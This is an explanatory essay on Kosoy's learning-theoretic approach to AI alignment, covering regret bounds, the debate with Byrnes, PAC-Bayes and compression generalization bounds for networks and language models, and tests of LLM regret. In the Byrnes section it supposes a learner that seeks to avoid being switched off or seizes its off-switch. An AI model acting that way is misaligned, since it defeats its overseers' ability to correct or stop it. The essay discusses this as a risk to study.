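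A cryptographer who proves that a protocol is secure usually shows that anyone who broke it could also solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but many capable people have tried and failed to find a fast method, so the assumption has strong support. Kosoy wants arguments like this for alignment. In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, she complained that debates about whether a design is safe rest on "hand waving philosophical arguments". A long informal argument is fragile. If it has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about 35%. A proof removes the doubt about the steps, so only the assumptions need checking.

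The comparison makes alignment's assumptions look better supported than they are, though. Anyone can attack the factoring problem on paper, and years of failed attacks are evidence that it is hard. There is no such record for the assumption that a human adviser never walks into a trap, and testing it properly might involve a trap. Pathak had a similar worry about another proposal for guaranteeing what an AI will do. If a proof assumes a particular model of the world, it is unclear what the guarantee is worth when the world differs from it. Classical generalization bounds assume much less, since they hold for any distribution as long as the training and test data both come from it.

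Kosoy also thinks a theory helps people who never calculate anything with it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares this to designing engines, which is much easier for someone who knows what heat, work and entropy are. The concept of a trap may already help in this way, because it prompts engineers to ask which mistakes an agent could undo. But a theory can also give people bad intuitions. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 blog post about the experiments with random labels, notes that anyone who took the VC-dimension bounds to be roughly tight would have concluded that a network with even 100,000 weights was useless on new data. By the time of those experiments, networks with tens of millions of weights were winning image-recognition contests.

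Her argument about extrapolation is stronger. A measured trend can continue until the system's behaviour suddenly changes or developers switch to a different algorithm, and without a theory nobody would see either change coming. She told Petillo that empirical models of AI predict one step ahead when the cliff is three steps ahead. Climate scientists know how carbon dioxide causes warming, even though they can't say exactly how much warming a given amount will cause. If they had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could argue forever about the cause.

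This shows why a good theory would be valuable, but not that any theory is better than none. The norm-based bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter tested rose with the size of the training set while the test error fell, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected the error to rise. Kosoy wants theory and experiment to work together, and admits that her own work has had little contact with experiments. She also argues that theorists needn't wait for data, because algorithms are mathematical objects. Theorists do need to know which properties of the real world to assume, and she thinks existing knowledge of physics and other sciences may be enough. Image classifiers are a discouraging precedent, since they depend on a relation between photographs and their labels that nobody has derived from physics.

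### What Kosoy says about deep learning

Kosoy told Petillo that she doesn't build her theory around deep learning because nobody understands it mathematically. Researchers know a lot about which functions a network can represent, but not which ones gradient descent will find. For arbitrary data, learning can be intractable for every algorithm, even when some setting of the network's weights would fit the data exactly. Since networks do learn from text, sound and images, she infers that real data share some property that makes learning easier, and that a property this general should have a simple mathematical description.

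Her best guess is compositionality, meaning that the world consists of parts that one can largely understand separately. If an agent knows that twenty switches don't affect one another, it can learn twenty models with two states each instead of one model with 1,048,576 states. The 2026 online discussion *Wait, you mean many people don't already see things this way?* notes that different groups of theorists already work with compositionality, modularity and a bias towards simplicity. But it describes these as isolated explanations of isolated phenomena, and says people still propose rival accounts of generalization.

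Kosoy suspects that deep learning already uses something like the prior she is looking for. In a comment on an essay by Byrnes, she went further and claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those that use deep networks, must have an average regret that vanishes in the long run under some natural prior. In her view, people can't yet describe that prior or say how fast the regret vanishes. Her claim is partly a matter of definition, since she would not call an algorithm reasonable if its average regret didn't vanish under any natural prior.

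Yet in 2023 she gave deep learning theory a low priority because academics already study it and because a breakthrough could make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe. She acknowledged that other parts of her agenda may also carry that risk. They surely do, because an efficient algorithm for her ideal prior would be a powerful AI technique no matter who discovered it.

The first reason depends on how much progress the academics make. *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a response to a paper that predicts a scientific theory of deep learning, reports pessimism almost everywhere, including among people who used to work on such theories. It adds that all but perhaps three or four groups of independent safety researchers gave up hope of one long ago. A commenter on the review was more impressed by the field, but agreed that it has had great trouble connecting with the most advanced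 language models. Even a successful theory of this kind might not answer Kosoy's questions, which are about agents.

Kosoy's position seems to have shifted since. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated proposal to hire a third researcher for her laboratory, lists compositional learning as a main focus. She writes that it may explain how deep learning generalizes, or else lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees. She also continues to work with academic theorists. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory lists her talk on "Ambiguous Online Learning".

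### The exchange with Byrnes

Byrnes admires Kosoy's work but doubts that safety can be divided into a condition and an algorithm. He imagines an AI that needs the concept of entropy to make good predictions, in a world where nobody has invented it. He thinks the AI would have to notice odd patterns, decide which ones to pursue and learn which habits of thought are useful, because it wouldn't find the concept by updating the weights on a list of hypotheses. An AI that works this way is already pursuing goals while it builds its picture of the world, and it might realize that it could learn more if nobody could switch it off.

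The Hippocratic scheme needs such an AI. If a researcher is about to write down an original idea, an AI can't forecast the consequences unless it has already had the idea itself. Byrnes therefore thinks the dangerous part of the problem is in the learning algorithm, which Kosoy's condition doesn't specify.

Byrnes also gave a lot of weight to the possibility that no human-level learner has a strong guarantee. Regret bounds reminded him of slot machines, and he couldn't see how they would carry over to an AI that has to invent concepts nobody can list in advance. Kosoy answered that a theorem can cover every case without its author imagining each one, just as the programmers of the Go-playing system AlphaGo never foresaw its strategies. She cited human brains and deep learning as evidence that powerful general learners exist. Since no algorithm can learn everything, she argued, these learners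 must be good at some particular range of hypotheses, and their generality suggests that the range has a simple description. Byrnes objected that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo. Kosoy agreed, but said the purpose of research is to get things people don't yet have.

Byrnes then reconstructed the safety argument he thought she had in mind. The AI has a proven regret bound, and seizing the off-switch would score very badly on the objective, so the AI won't seize it. He thought this was too easy, because if a type of learner tends to develop the wrong goals, and the wrong goals lead to bad scores, no regret bound holds for that type of learner in general. A bound could hold only for versions with some feature that prevents them from developing the wrong goals, and the proof would have to show that the feature works. He predicted that any proof for a human-level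 learner would contain a "Lemma 1: This learning algorithm will be aligned." Whoever proved the lemma would have solved the alignment problem and would no longer need the regret bound.

Kosoy thought this was circular, because she couldn't see what the lemma would state other than some sort of performance guarantee. So Byrnes defined alignment by what happens inside the AI. Suppose the AI builds a model of the world, marks some things in the model as goals and plans to achieve them. It is aligned if those goals match the objective its designers gave it and continue to match as the model improves. He conceded that this might turn out to be equivalent to a statement about performance, but he still expected mathematicians to prove alignment first and derive the performance from it.

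Kosoy replied with a sketch of how an agent could pursue subgoals without such a lemma. In her sketch, the environment has several levels, and the higher levels change more slowly. For example, an agent moves around a room in seconds and between rooms in minutes. If it spends most of its time near the door, that habit works like a single action, "leave the room", at the level of the whole building. The agent can plan at each level by choosing among habits at the level below, and under some assumptions this should take far less computation than planning over every state at once. She hoped, but had not shown, that an agent could also learn such an environment efficiently.

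Kosoy is right that a regret bound covers every failure that loses enough reward, whatever goes on inside the agent, but Byrnes is also right that someone still has to prove the bound, and that the proof must rule out whatever would make the agent fail. Existing proofs don't settle whether this involves discussing goals explicitly. The proof for UCRL2 never mentions the agent's goals drifting, but UCRL2 plans directly from estimated rewards and has no goals of its own that could drift. When Byrnes suggested that Kosoy's approach moves the safety problem into the search for an algorithm, she said she had never denied that the search is a safety problem. She thought that research without a special focus on safety could do much of the searching, and that she would work on it herself if someone had already defined "safe" precisely.

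### From working learners to provable ones

In one sense, every working learner has a guarantee. A brain, for example, has low regret by definition if its hypothesis class is all the environments in which it does well. But this theorem is useless, because the only way to find out whether an environment belongs to the class is to put the brain in it. Kosoy needs a description of the class that someone can check an environment against without running the learner, and whether a short one exists is an empirical question. The success of similar networks on text, sound and images is evidence that one does. But the differences between those networks took a lot of trial and error to work out, and Kosoy herself notes that many details of network design matter for reasons nobody understands.

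Even if a short description exists, people may be unable to prove a good bound from it. Kosoy concedes this for the brain, which need not be a clean implementation of any algorithm, and she would accept a well-supported conjecture in place of a proof. In the discussion of *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a commenter defended partial theories by imagining people who want to know whether the sun will explode but have only early twentieth-century physics. Their theories would explain very little until enough pieces came together. The post's author replied that physicists of that time already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from. Deep learning theorists have statistical regularities and some idealized limits, but hardly any account of how training produces a capable system.

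The argument from brains has a bigger gap. A safety guarantee has to be about an objective that the designers choose. People are good at getting what they want in environments their ancestors never saw, but what they want isn't what evolution selected for. Evolution selected them for having descendants, and they use contraceptives. Kosoy told Petillo something similar, that enough brute-force optimization will eventually produce capable agents, as evolution did, but nothing comparable pulls those agents towards human values. So by her own account, the existence of brains supports the existence of guarantees about capability. The safety argument also needs a learner of that power to have low regret on a reward that somebody else picked, and brains don't show that this is possible.

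Deep networks are somewhat better evidence, because their designers do choose the training objective. But the designers mostly observe success on that objective in situations like those in training, whereas the guarantee has to cover an agent that meets new situations and has new options.

### What this leaves for systems already trained

A specification for a future agent gives no assurance about an already trained network. Kosoy told Petillo that her theory could still have an effect in three ways. Researchers might use it to design new algorithms that replace deep learning. They might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or at least with strong conjectures about how deep learning works. Failing that, they might design practical systems by analogy with simple ones they can prove things about.

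New algorithms would benefit most from the separation, since their designers could choose them to fit the theorems. But they would have to compete with deep networks and be ready in time, so the case for starting again with them is weaker if little time remains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has supported Kosoy's work, turned to influencing policy because it thought too little time remained to develop such a theory. Kosoy disagreed. In 2023 she expected AI that threatens human existence to be multiple decades away. She also argued that policies to slow AI down would only delay it, and that people would need to use the delay to develop theory.

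Machine learning already uses algorithms modelled on ones with proofs. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and theorists have proved that it converges under suitable conditions. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, because real problems have too many states to list. It is often useful, but the convergence proof doesn't apply to it. Similarly, a safety proof for one agent wouldn't apply to another that was only modelled on it, and in that case a failure could be catastrophic.

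The remaining option is a theory of the networks themselves, which Kosoy has mostly left to others. The UK's AI Security Institute wants researchers to identify what shapes a network's behaviour during training and use those factors to control it. Some theorists are also trying to prove regret bounds for existing designs. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) treats networks, including transformers, as forecasters and measures their regret in log-loss. Because a single bound for every member of a large class is often vacuous, it uses bounds that vary from one member to another. Even if such a bound were tight for a real network, it would cover only the network's forecasts, and good forecasts don't guarantee good choices of action.

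## The view that only one kind of bound failed

A very large hypothesis class may do no harm if the learner prefers its simpler members. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that theorems for this case have existed for decades. In his view, the experiments with random labels discredited only measures such as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which penalize a class for being able to fit noise. If he is right, those experiments count against regret bounds only to the extent that regret bounds resemble the bounds based on those measures.

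Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its degree. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line, because the higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the curve uses the higher terms and passes through every point. The polynomial can therefore memorize any data, but it still fits structured data sensibly. Wilson also points to Gaussian processes, an older statistical method. On CIFAR-10 with partly random labels, a Gaussian process fits every training label, and its test accuracy falls gradually as the share of random labels grows, as it did for the networks. He says that if deep learning requires a new theory of generalization, the polynomial does too.

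### A penalty for each predictor

The finite-class bound gives every predictor an equal share of the tolerated failure probability $\delta$, but the proof works just as well with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior $P$, whose weights sum to at most one, and allow predictor $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test error of a single predictor exceeds its training error by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a separate limit for each predictor. The failure probabilities still add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ in the class,

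$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

With equal weights, $P(h)=1/|H|$ and the weighted bound reduces to the finite-class bound. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces the weighted bound to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s. It allows the class to be infinite, and the penalty depends only on the weight of the predictor that training found. Wilson stresses that the prior doesn't have to be correct and that the training method doesn't have to use it. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

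A natural prior gives more weight to predictors with shorter descriptions, as AIXI's prior does for environments. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given network, but any file that reproduces the network gives an upper limit. If the file has $C$ bits, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}\;\le\;C\ln 2+2\ln C,$$

where the last term pays for marking where the file ends. Computing the bound therefore takes only the training error and the size of the file.

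Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. With $\delta=0.05$, its generalization gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{8{,}000\ln 2+2\ln 8{,}000+\ln 20}{100{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{5{,}545+18+3}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.24.$$

The network's test error is then at most 24%, with 95% confidence, no matter how many weights it had before compression.

The result is very different for random labels. Anyone with the images can recover the labels by running a network that memorized them, so the network's file also encodes the labels. For nearly all labellings of 50,000 images with ten categories, that takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the bound 1.07. The bound is therefore vacuous for the network that memorized and can be informative for the one that learned, a distinction that no measure of the class can make.

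The full PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single predictor with a distribution $Q$ over predictors. In McAllester's form, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\mathrm{err}(h)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\mathrm{err}_S(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac n\delta+2}{2n-1}}.$$

The KL divergence, $\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\ln(Q(h)/P(h))]$, measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one predictor, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, as before. If $Q$ is spread evenly over 1,024 predictors that each have a prior weight of $2^{-8{,}000}$, the divergence is $7{,}990\ln 2$, which is ten bits less than for one of those predictors alone. The reduction can be much larger for a neural network, because a vast number of slightly different weight settings fit the data about equally well.

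### Informative bounds for image classifiers

The one-kilobyte network is hypothetical, and ordinary networks don't compress nearly that well. The bound for 50,000 images passes 1 at about 18 kilobytes. Even at one bit per weight, the small Inception network takes up about 200 kilobytes, which gives a bound of 3.4. So researchers have had to look for networks that are unusually easy to describe.

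Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, did this by adding noise to the weights. They trained six fully connected networks, with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They then adjusted the weights and the amount of noise on each one to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. More noise spreads $Q$ over more networks, which brings it closer to the prior, but too much noise makes the networks fit the data poorly. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

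The bounds on the noisy networks' test error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the actual error was about 3%. As far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, these were the first informative bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. The KL divergence for these networks was between 5,144 and 8,558, compared with 201,131 for a network trained on random labels, whose bound was vacuous at 135%.

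In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues instead restricted training to a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix turned into changes to all the network's weights. The file needs to hold only the list, rounded and compressed, because a random seed reproduces the matrix and the starting weights. For MNIST, the best file was 0.38 kilobytes. The table gives their 95% confidence bounds on test error.

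| Dataset | Prior fixed before training | Prior learned from part of the training data | Error of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

The bounds also depended on the structure of the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, every bound rose to 100%. When they shuffled the pixels, convolutional networks no longer compressed better than fully connected ones or had better bounds.

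Wilson cites the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. But the 2022 paper, which he co-wrote, gives a good reason to discount that figure. The researchers trained a network on part of the data, centred the prior on that network, and computed the bound on the rest. The final network hardly differed from the first, so the KL divergence was close to zero and the bound amounted to a test on held-out data. It doesn't cover what the network learned while the researchers were building the prior. The bound that covers all of the learning is 58.2%, which is informative but far above the error rates of good networks.

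### Informative bounds for language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-loss, the usual measure of its errors, has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. The standard remedy is to mix the model's forecast with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.01$, the loss on each token can't exceed $\log_2(50{,}000/0.01)$, or about 22 bits.

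Tokens in the same document also depend on one another. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by treating whole documents as the independent examples. That leaves far fewer examples, so they had to compress the models severely. They trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, in a restricted form similar to the one for images and obtained a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The restriction raised the model's loss on fresh text from 4.35 bits to 10.53 and often made its writing ungrammatical.

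In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents. They used an inequality for martingales, such as running totals in which each new step has an expected value of zero given everything before it. A model's loss on each token, minus its expected loss given the preceding text, is such a step, so the tokens don't have to be independent. With 9 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 1.2 trillion for Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounding the weights after normal training was enough.

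| Model | Examples | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, original | Documents | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, compressed during training | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, rounded after training | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

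The GPT-2 bound reflects more than the frequencies of common words. When Lotfi and colleagues applied the same method to models that predict each token from only the few tokens before it, the best bound was 10.5.

The LLaMA2 results support Wilson's argument less than they seem to. At 2 bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 billion bits. There are about $2^{14\text{ billion}}$ possible networks with that layout and precision, so assigning them all equal prior probability would lead to nearly the same penalty. The bound is informative mainly because there are about 86 tokens for every bit, and a preference for simple networks contributes little. The results for image classifiers are better evidence for Wilson. The class of networks there was far too large for the data (the small Inception network had 33 bits for every image even at one bit per weight), so the bound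 depended on finding a network with a short description.

Counting bits also explains why the bound is worse for the largest LLaMA2 model. Ten times as many weights on the same data multiplies the penalty by about $\sqrt{10}$, which outweighs the better fit. But developers who want the best model for a given amount of computing increase the data along with the model, to about 20 tokens per weight. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study this case. They bound the gap by

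$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{(loss from rounding)},\qquad \mathcal C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens, $b$ the bits per weight and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. $\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token, and the third term is the cost of mixing in random guesses. In earlier token-level bounds, the main term grew with $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$. Here it grows with $\mathcal C$ itself, which is an improvement when $\mathcal C$ is small.

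For a typical model with 3 bits per weight, $\mathcal C$ is about 1/9 and the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, so the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound on the model's loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. Finzi and colleagues also computed the bound for the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They left out the largest, which no longer worked after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. The bound improved with size because $\Sigma$ and the loss from rounding both fell. The two largest terms depend on the ratio of weights to tokens and did not improve.

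They also used the area between a model's training curve and its final loss to estimate how much information the model gains in training. This estimate grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of weights. At the sizes they tested, the resulting bounds were worse than those from rounding, but the trend suggests that they would be better somewhere above 20 billion weights.

*Requential Coding* (2026) turns that trend into a proof by encoding a model through training data that the model itself generates. With the data held at 2 billion tokens, both its bounds and the real test loss improve as the models get larger. Bounds based on rounding are competitive only for small models trained for a long time. The improvement with size supports Wilson more strongly than the LLaMA2 results do, because a penalty based on the number of weights would grow with the model.

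### Bayesian regret bounds also depend on the prior

In the log-loss inequality for Bayesian mixtures, the penalty for a hypothesis is $\ln(1/w(\nu))$, however many other hypotheses there are. A forecaster whose prior gives the true environment a weight of $2^{-8{,}000}$ loses at most 5,545 nats more than one that knew the environment from the start, or 0.11 nats per step over 50,000 steps. So not all regret bounds repeat the mistake of the VC bound, though the bound for UCRL2 does, since it depends only on the numbers of states and actions and the diameter. The infra-Bayesian prediction market is an intermediate case. Its bound contains $\ln|H|$ only because the bettors start with equal wealth. If a bettor started with a share $w$, the same argument would limit the total error to $\ln\frac{1}{w\delta}$.

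However, a regret bound uses the weight of the true environment, which we don't know, while a PAC-Bayes bound uses the weight of the predictor that training found, which we can calculate from the size of its file. For a forecaster, we can partly get around this because the log-loss inequality holds for every hypothesis in the class. If the exact truth has a negligible weight, we can compare the forecaster with a rough approximation that has a short description. This reduces the penalty but worsens the fit, the same trade-off as in compressing a network.

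This doesn't carry over to choosing actions. In the password environment, a uniform prior gives each 20-bit password a weight of $2^{-20}$, so the mixture's extra log-loss is at most 14 nats. But the agent needs about half a million guesses on average before it earns any reward. The prior weight limits how badly the agent forecasts, but the reward it loses while exploring can be exponentially larger than its extra log-loss. Wilson's argument therefore answers the analogy with VC bounds well for forecasting, but much less well for reward.

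### Networks that the bounds don't cover

An informative bound often applies to a different network from the one people use. Dziugaite and Roy's bound covers a network whose weights get fresh noise at each prediction. The 12.12 bits for GPT-2 small apply to a model that produces poor text, while the bound for the ordinary GPT-2 small was 70.76. Lotfi and colleagues left open whether a bound on a compressed image classifier could be extended to the original, and a network may generalize very well without being compressible. More generally, Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound computed only from the sample and the predictor can be tight for every algorithm.

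In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a smaller version of a classifier can have a much better bound than the original. Deleting the noise weights learned in training leaves a classifier that is right on every input. If the signal has few coordinates, this classifier also has a short description, so a compression bound for it would be excellent. The original classifier also generalizes almost perfectly, but some PAC-Bayes bounds for it are nearly vacuous because it fails when the noise in its training data changes sign. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* even lists Dziugaite and Roy's bound among those that rely on uniform convergence. So Wilson's division between the bounds that failed and those that survived is less clean than he suggests.

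The bounds also don't explain why training finds networks that can be compressed. Wilson thinks simple solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. But he calls the stronger preference for simplicity in larger models an open question, and Finzi and colleagues say their argument doesn't explain why the information in a model is low.

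Zhang and Louis doubt that a tight bound is a sign of the right explanation. Compressed networks often have a substantial training error although the originals have almost none, so they argue that the bound may mostly measure the quality of the compression method. They also found that the KL divergence in Lotfi and colleagues' image bounds hardly changed as the training set grew, although a good measure should reflect how more data changes the learning problem. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the bounds explain generalization, but it doesn't affect the guarantee they provide.

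### Held-out data as the simplest guarantee

People who only want a guarantee can get a better one by setting some data aside. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) suggests that deep learning works partly because researchers use a validation set to choose among models, and it proves a bound for this practice by applying the finite-class bound to the set of candidate models. With 10,000 held-out images and 95% confidence, the margin grows from 1.4 percentage points for a single network to 2.3 for the best of 1,000 models and 3.0 for the best of a million. The candidates can depend on the training data in any way, but not on the held-out data, a condition researchers break if they keep adjusting a model after looking at its validation score.

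These guarantees cover the network that people will use, and they are much tighter than the compression bounds. This method bounds the small Inception network's error on CIFAR-10 at about 16%, compared with a bound of 58.2% for the best compressed network. But as Gastpar and colleagues point out, a good theory would also predict what a learning algorithm will do under a wide range of conditions, and a validation set only measures the result. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) demonstrates the difference on language models trained to judge text. Add-on modules with similar validation errors had similar validation bounds, even when their description lengths differed by a factor of about a thousand. The PAC-Bayes bounds, however, depended systematically on how well the modules compressed.

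### Agents that change their own data

Held-out tests and the compression bounds for classifiers both assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose a company trains a model to set prices, using records from the years when people set them. Held-out records can show how well the model predicts sales under the old pricing. Once the model sets the prices, customers and competitors respond, and the new records come from a different distribution, which neither the test nor the bound covers.

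Testing complete episodes solves part of this problem. If an agent no longer learns and each episode starts afresh, its average reward over 10,000 independent test episodes estimates its expected reward to within 1.4% of the range of possible rewards. This estimate isn't reliable for an agent that keeps learning or whose actions permanently change its surroundings. Testing also doesn't bound regret, because it doesn't measure how much a better policy would have earned.

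Generalization bounds can cover models trained by reinforcement learning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) develops compression bounds for language models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The penalty depends only on the size of the change to the pre-trained weights, whatever the training procedure. But the model's answer to one problem doesn't affect which problem it gets next, whereas an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later.

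The token-level bounds come closest to covering an agent, because the martingale inequality doesn't require independent data. For any fixed predictor, it would hold even if the learner's own choices had influenced the text. But it bounds the average loss over contexts that have already occurred, with only the next token redrawn. Lotfi and colleagues state that their bound doesn't cover new contexts, and an agent creates new contexts whenever it tries something it hasn't done before.

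## Whether trained systems behave like the agents in the theorems

Kosoy suspects that deep networks already have low regret under some prior that nobody can yet describe. Experiments can partly check this, but they bear on three separate claims. The first is that a trained system forecasts like a Bayesian on the kinds of task it was trained on. The second is that it acts with low regret on those tasks. The third, which matters most for safety, is that it does either of these things on new kinds of task.

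Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The agent that always pulls the arm paying 0.99 forecasts its own rewards perfectly but never finds the better arm. An agent could also choose well without forecasting well, by following a rule of thumb that happens to suit its training tasks.

### Forecasting on the training tasks

Suppose we train a network on many sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a different bias, and score its forecasts by log-loss. Let $\xi$ be the Bayesian mixture over the coins and $\rho$ the network's forecasts. As Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, point out, the network's average log-loss is

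$$H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty about the flips. The second is the KL divergence of the network's forecasts from the mixture's, which is zero only if they agree. A network that minimizes the loss perfectly is therefore a Bayesian forecaster, whatever its design. If the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it will forecast heads with probability 8/12 after seeing 7 heads in 10 flips. Its weights are fixed after training, so it adapts to a new coin only through that coin's earlier flips. A language model adapts to the examples in its prompt in the same way, and researchers call this in-context learning.

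Training is imperfect, so it takes experiments to show how close networks come to the agents in the theorems. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained agents with memory across many prediction and bandit tasks. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar in that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. This is evidence that trained networks forecast like Bayesians on their training tasks and, since those tasks included bandits, that they also act Bayes-optimally there. It is weaker evidence of low regret, because a Bayes-optimal agent can have linear regret in some of the environments in its class.

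*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) extends the approach to a much wider range of tasks. Its training data come from universal Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program. The target is Solomonoff induction, the Bayesian mixture over all computable sources of data under the same kind of prior as AIXI's. The paper concludes that such data can teach networks universal prediction strategies. Like AIXI, Solomonoff induction cannot be run on any computer, so networks can only approximate it. The training programs are also limited in length and running time. The results concern only prediction, since the networks take no actions.

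*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimates how likely training is to end at each function that fits the training data perfectly, and compares this with the function's Bayesian posterior probability. The two probabilities correlate well, and both are concentrated on a tiny fraction of the possible functions, mostly simple ones. This supports Kosoy's idea that deep learning has an implicit prior. But the result is about which classifier training produces, and a classifier that a Bayesian might have picked need not update its beliefs or choose actions well.

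Nobody can write down the prior behind a language model's training text, so researchers can't compute the ideal forecasts to compare with the model's. They can test for consistency instead. If the order of the flips carries no information, a Bayesian's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more flip. After 7 heads in 10, the next flip will move the forecast of heads to 9/13 or 8/13, and

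$$\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{13}+\frac{4}{12}\cdot\frac{8}{13}=\frac{8}{12}.$$

Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) uses it to study the question. A clear violation would mean that no prior of this kind could explain the model's forecasts. A model that has the property might still forecast poorly, since a model that always gives heads a probability of one half has it too.

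### Regret when the results of every action are visible

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence about regret. It mainly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with some weaker models. In each round, the model chose between two actions by giving each a probability, and then received the loss from both. The prompt contained the history of losses but no instruction to minimize regret.

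If $\pi_t(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in round $t$ and $\ell_t(a)$ is its loss, the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)\;-\;\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a).$$

This measure of regret compares the model with the best single action in hindsight, so a model that switches actions at the right times can have negative regret. The model also doesn't need to explore, because it learns the loss the other action would have produced.

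The losses were between 0 and 10. Some were random, and others followed a straight line or a wave over time. In most cases the regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard algorithms with proven regret bounds. One of these, follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), favours the action with the lowest total loss so far without committing to it entirely. Another, follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL), adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest result.

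In their longest runs, which lasted 500 rounds, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the total past loss of each action. They fitted a curve of the form $T^{\beta}$ to the regret, where an exponent $\beta$ below 1 suggests that regret grows sublinearly.

| Losses | GPT-4o | FTRL | FTPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
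| Wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Ten times as many rounds means about seven times the regret with an exponent of 0.85, and about four times with an exponent of 0.60. The figure for GPT-4o on the linear trend was not statistically significant.

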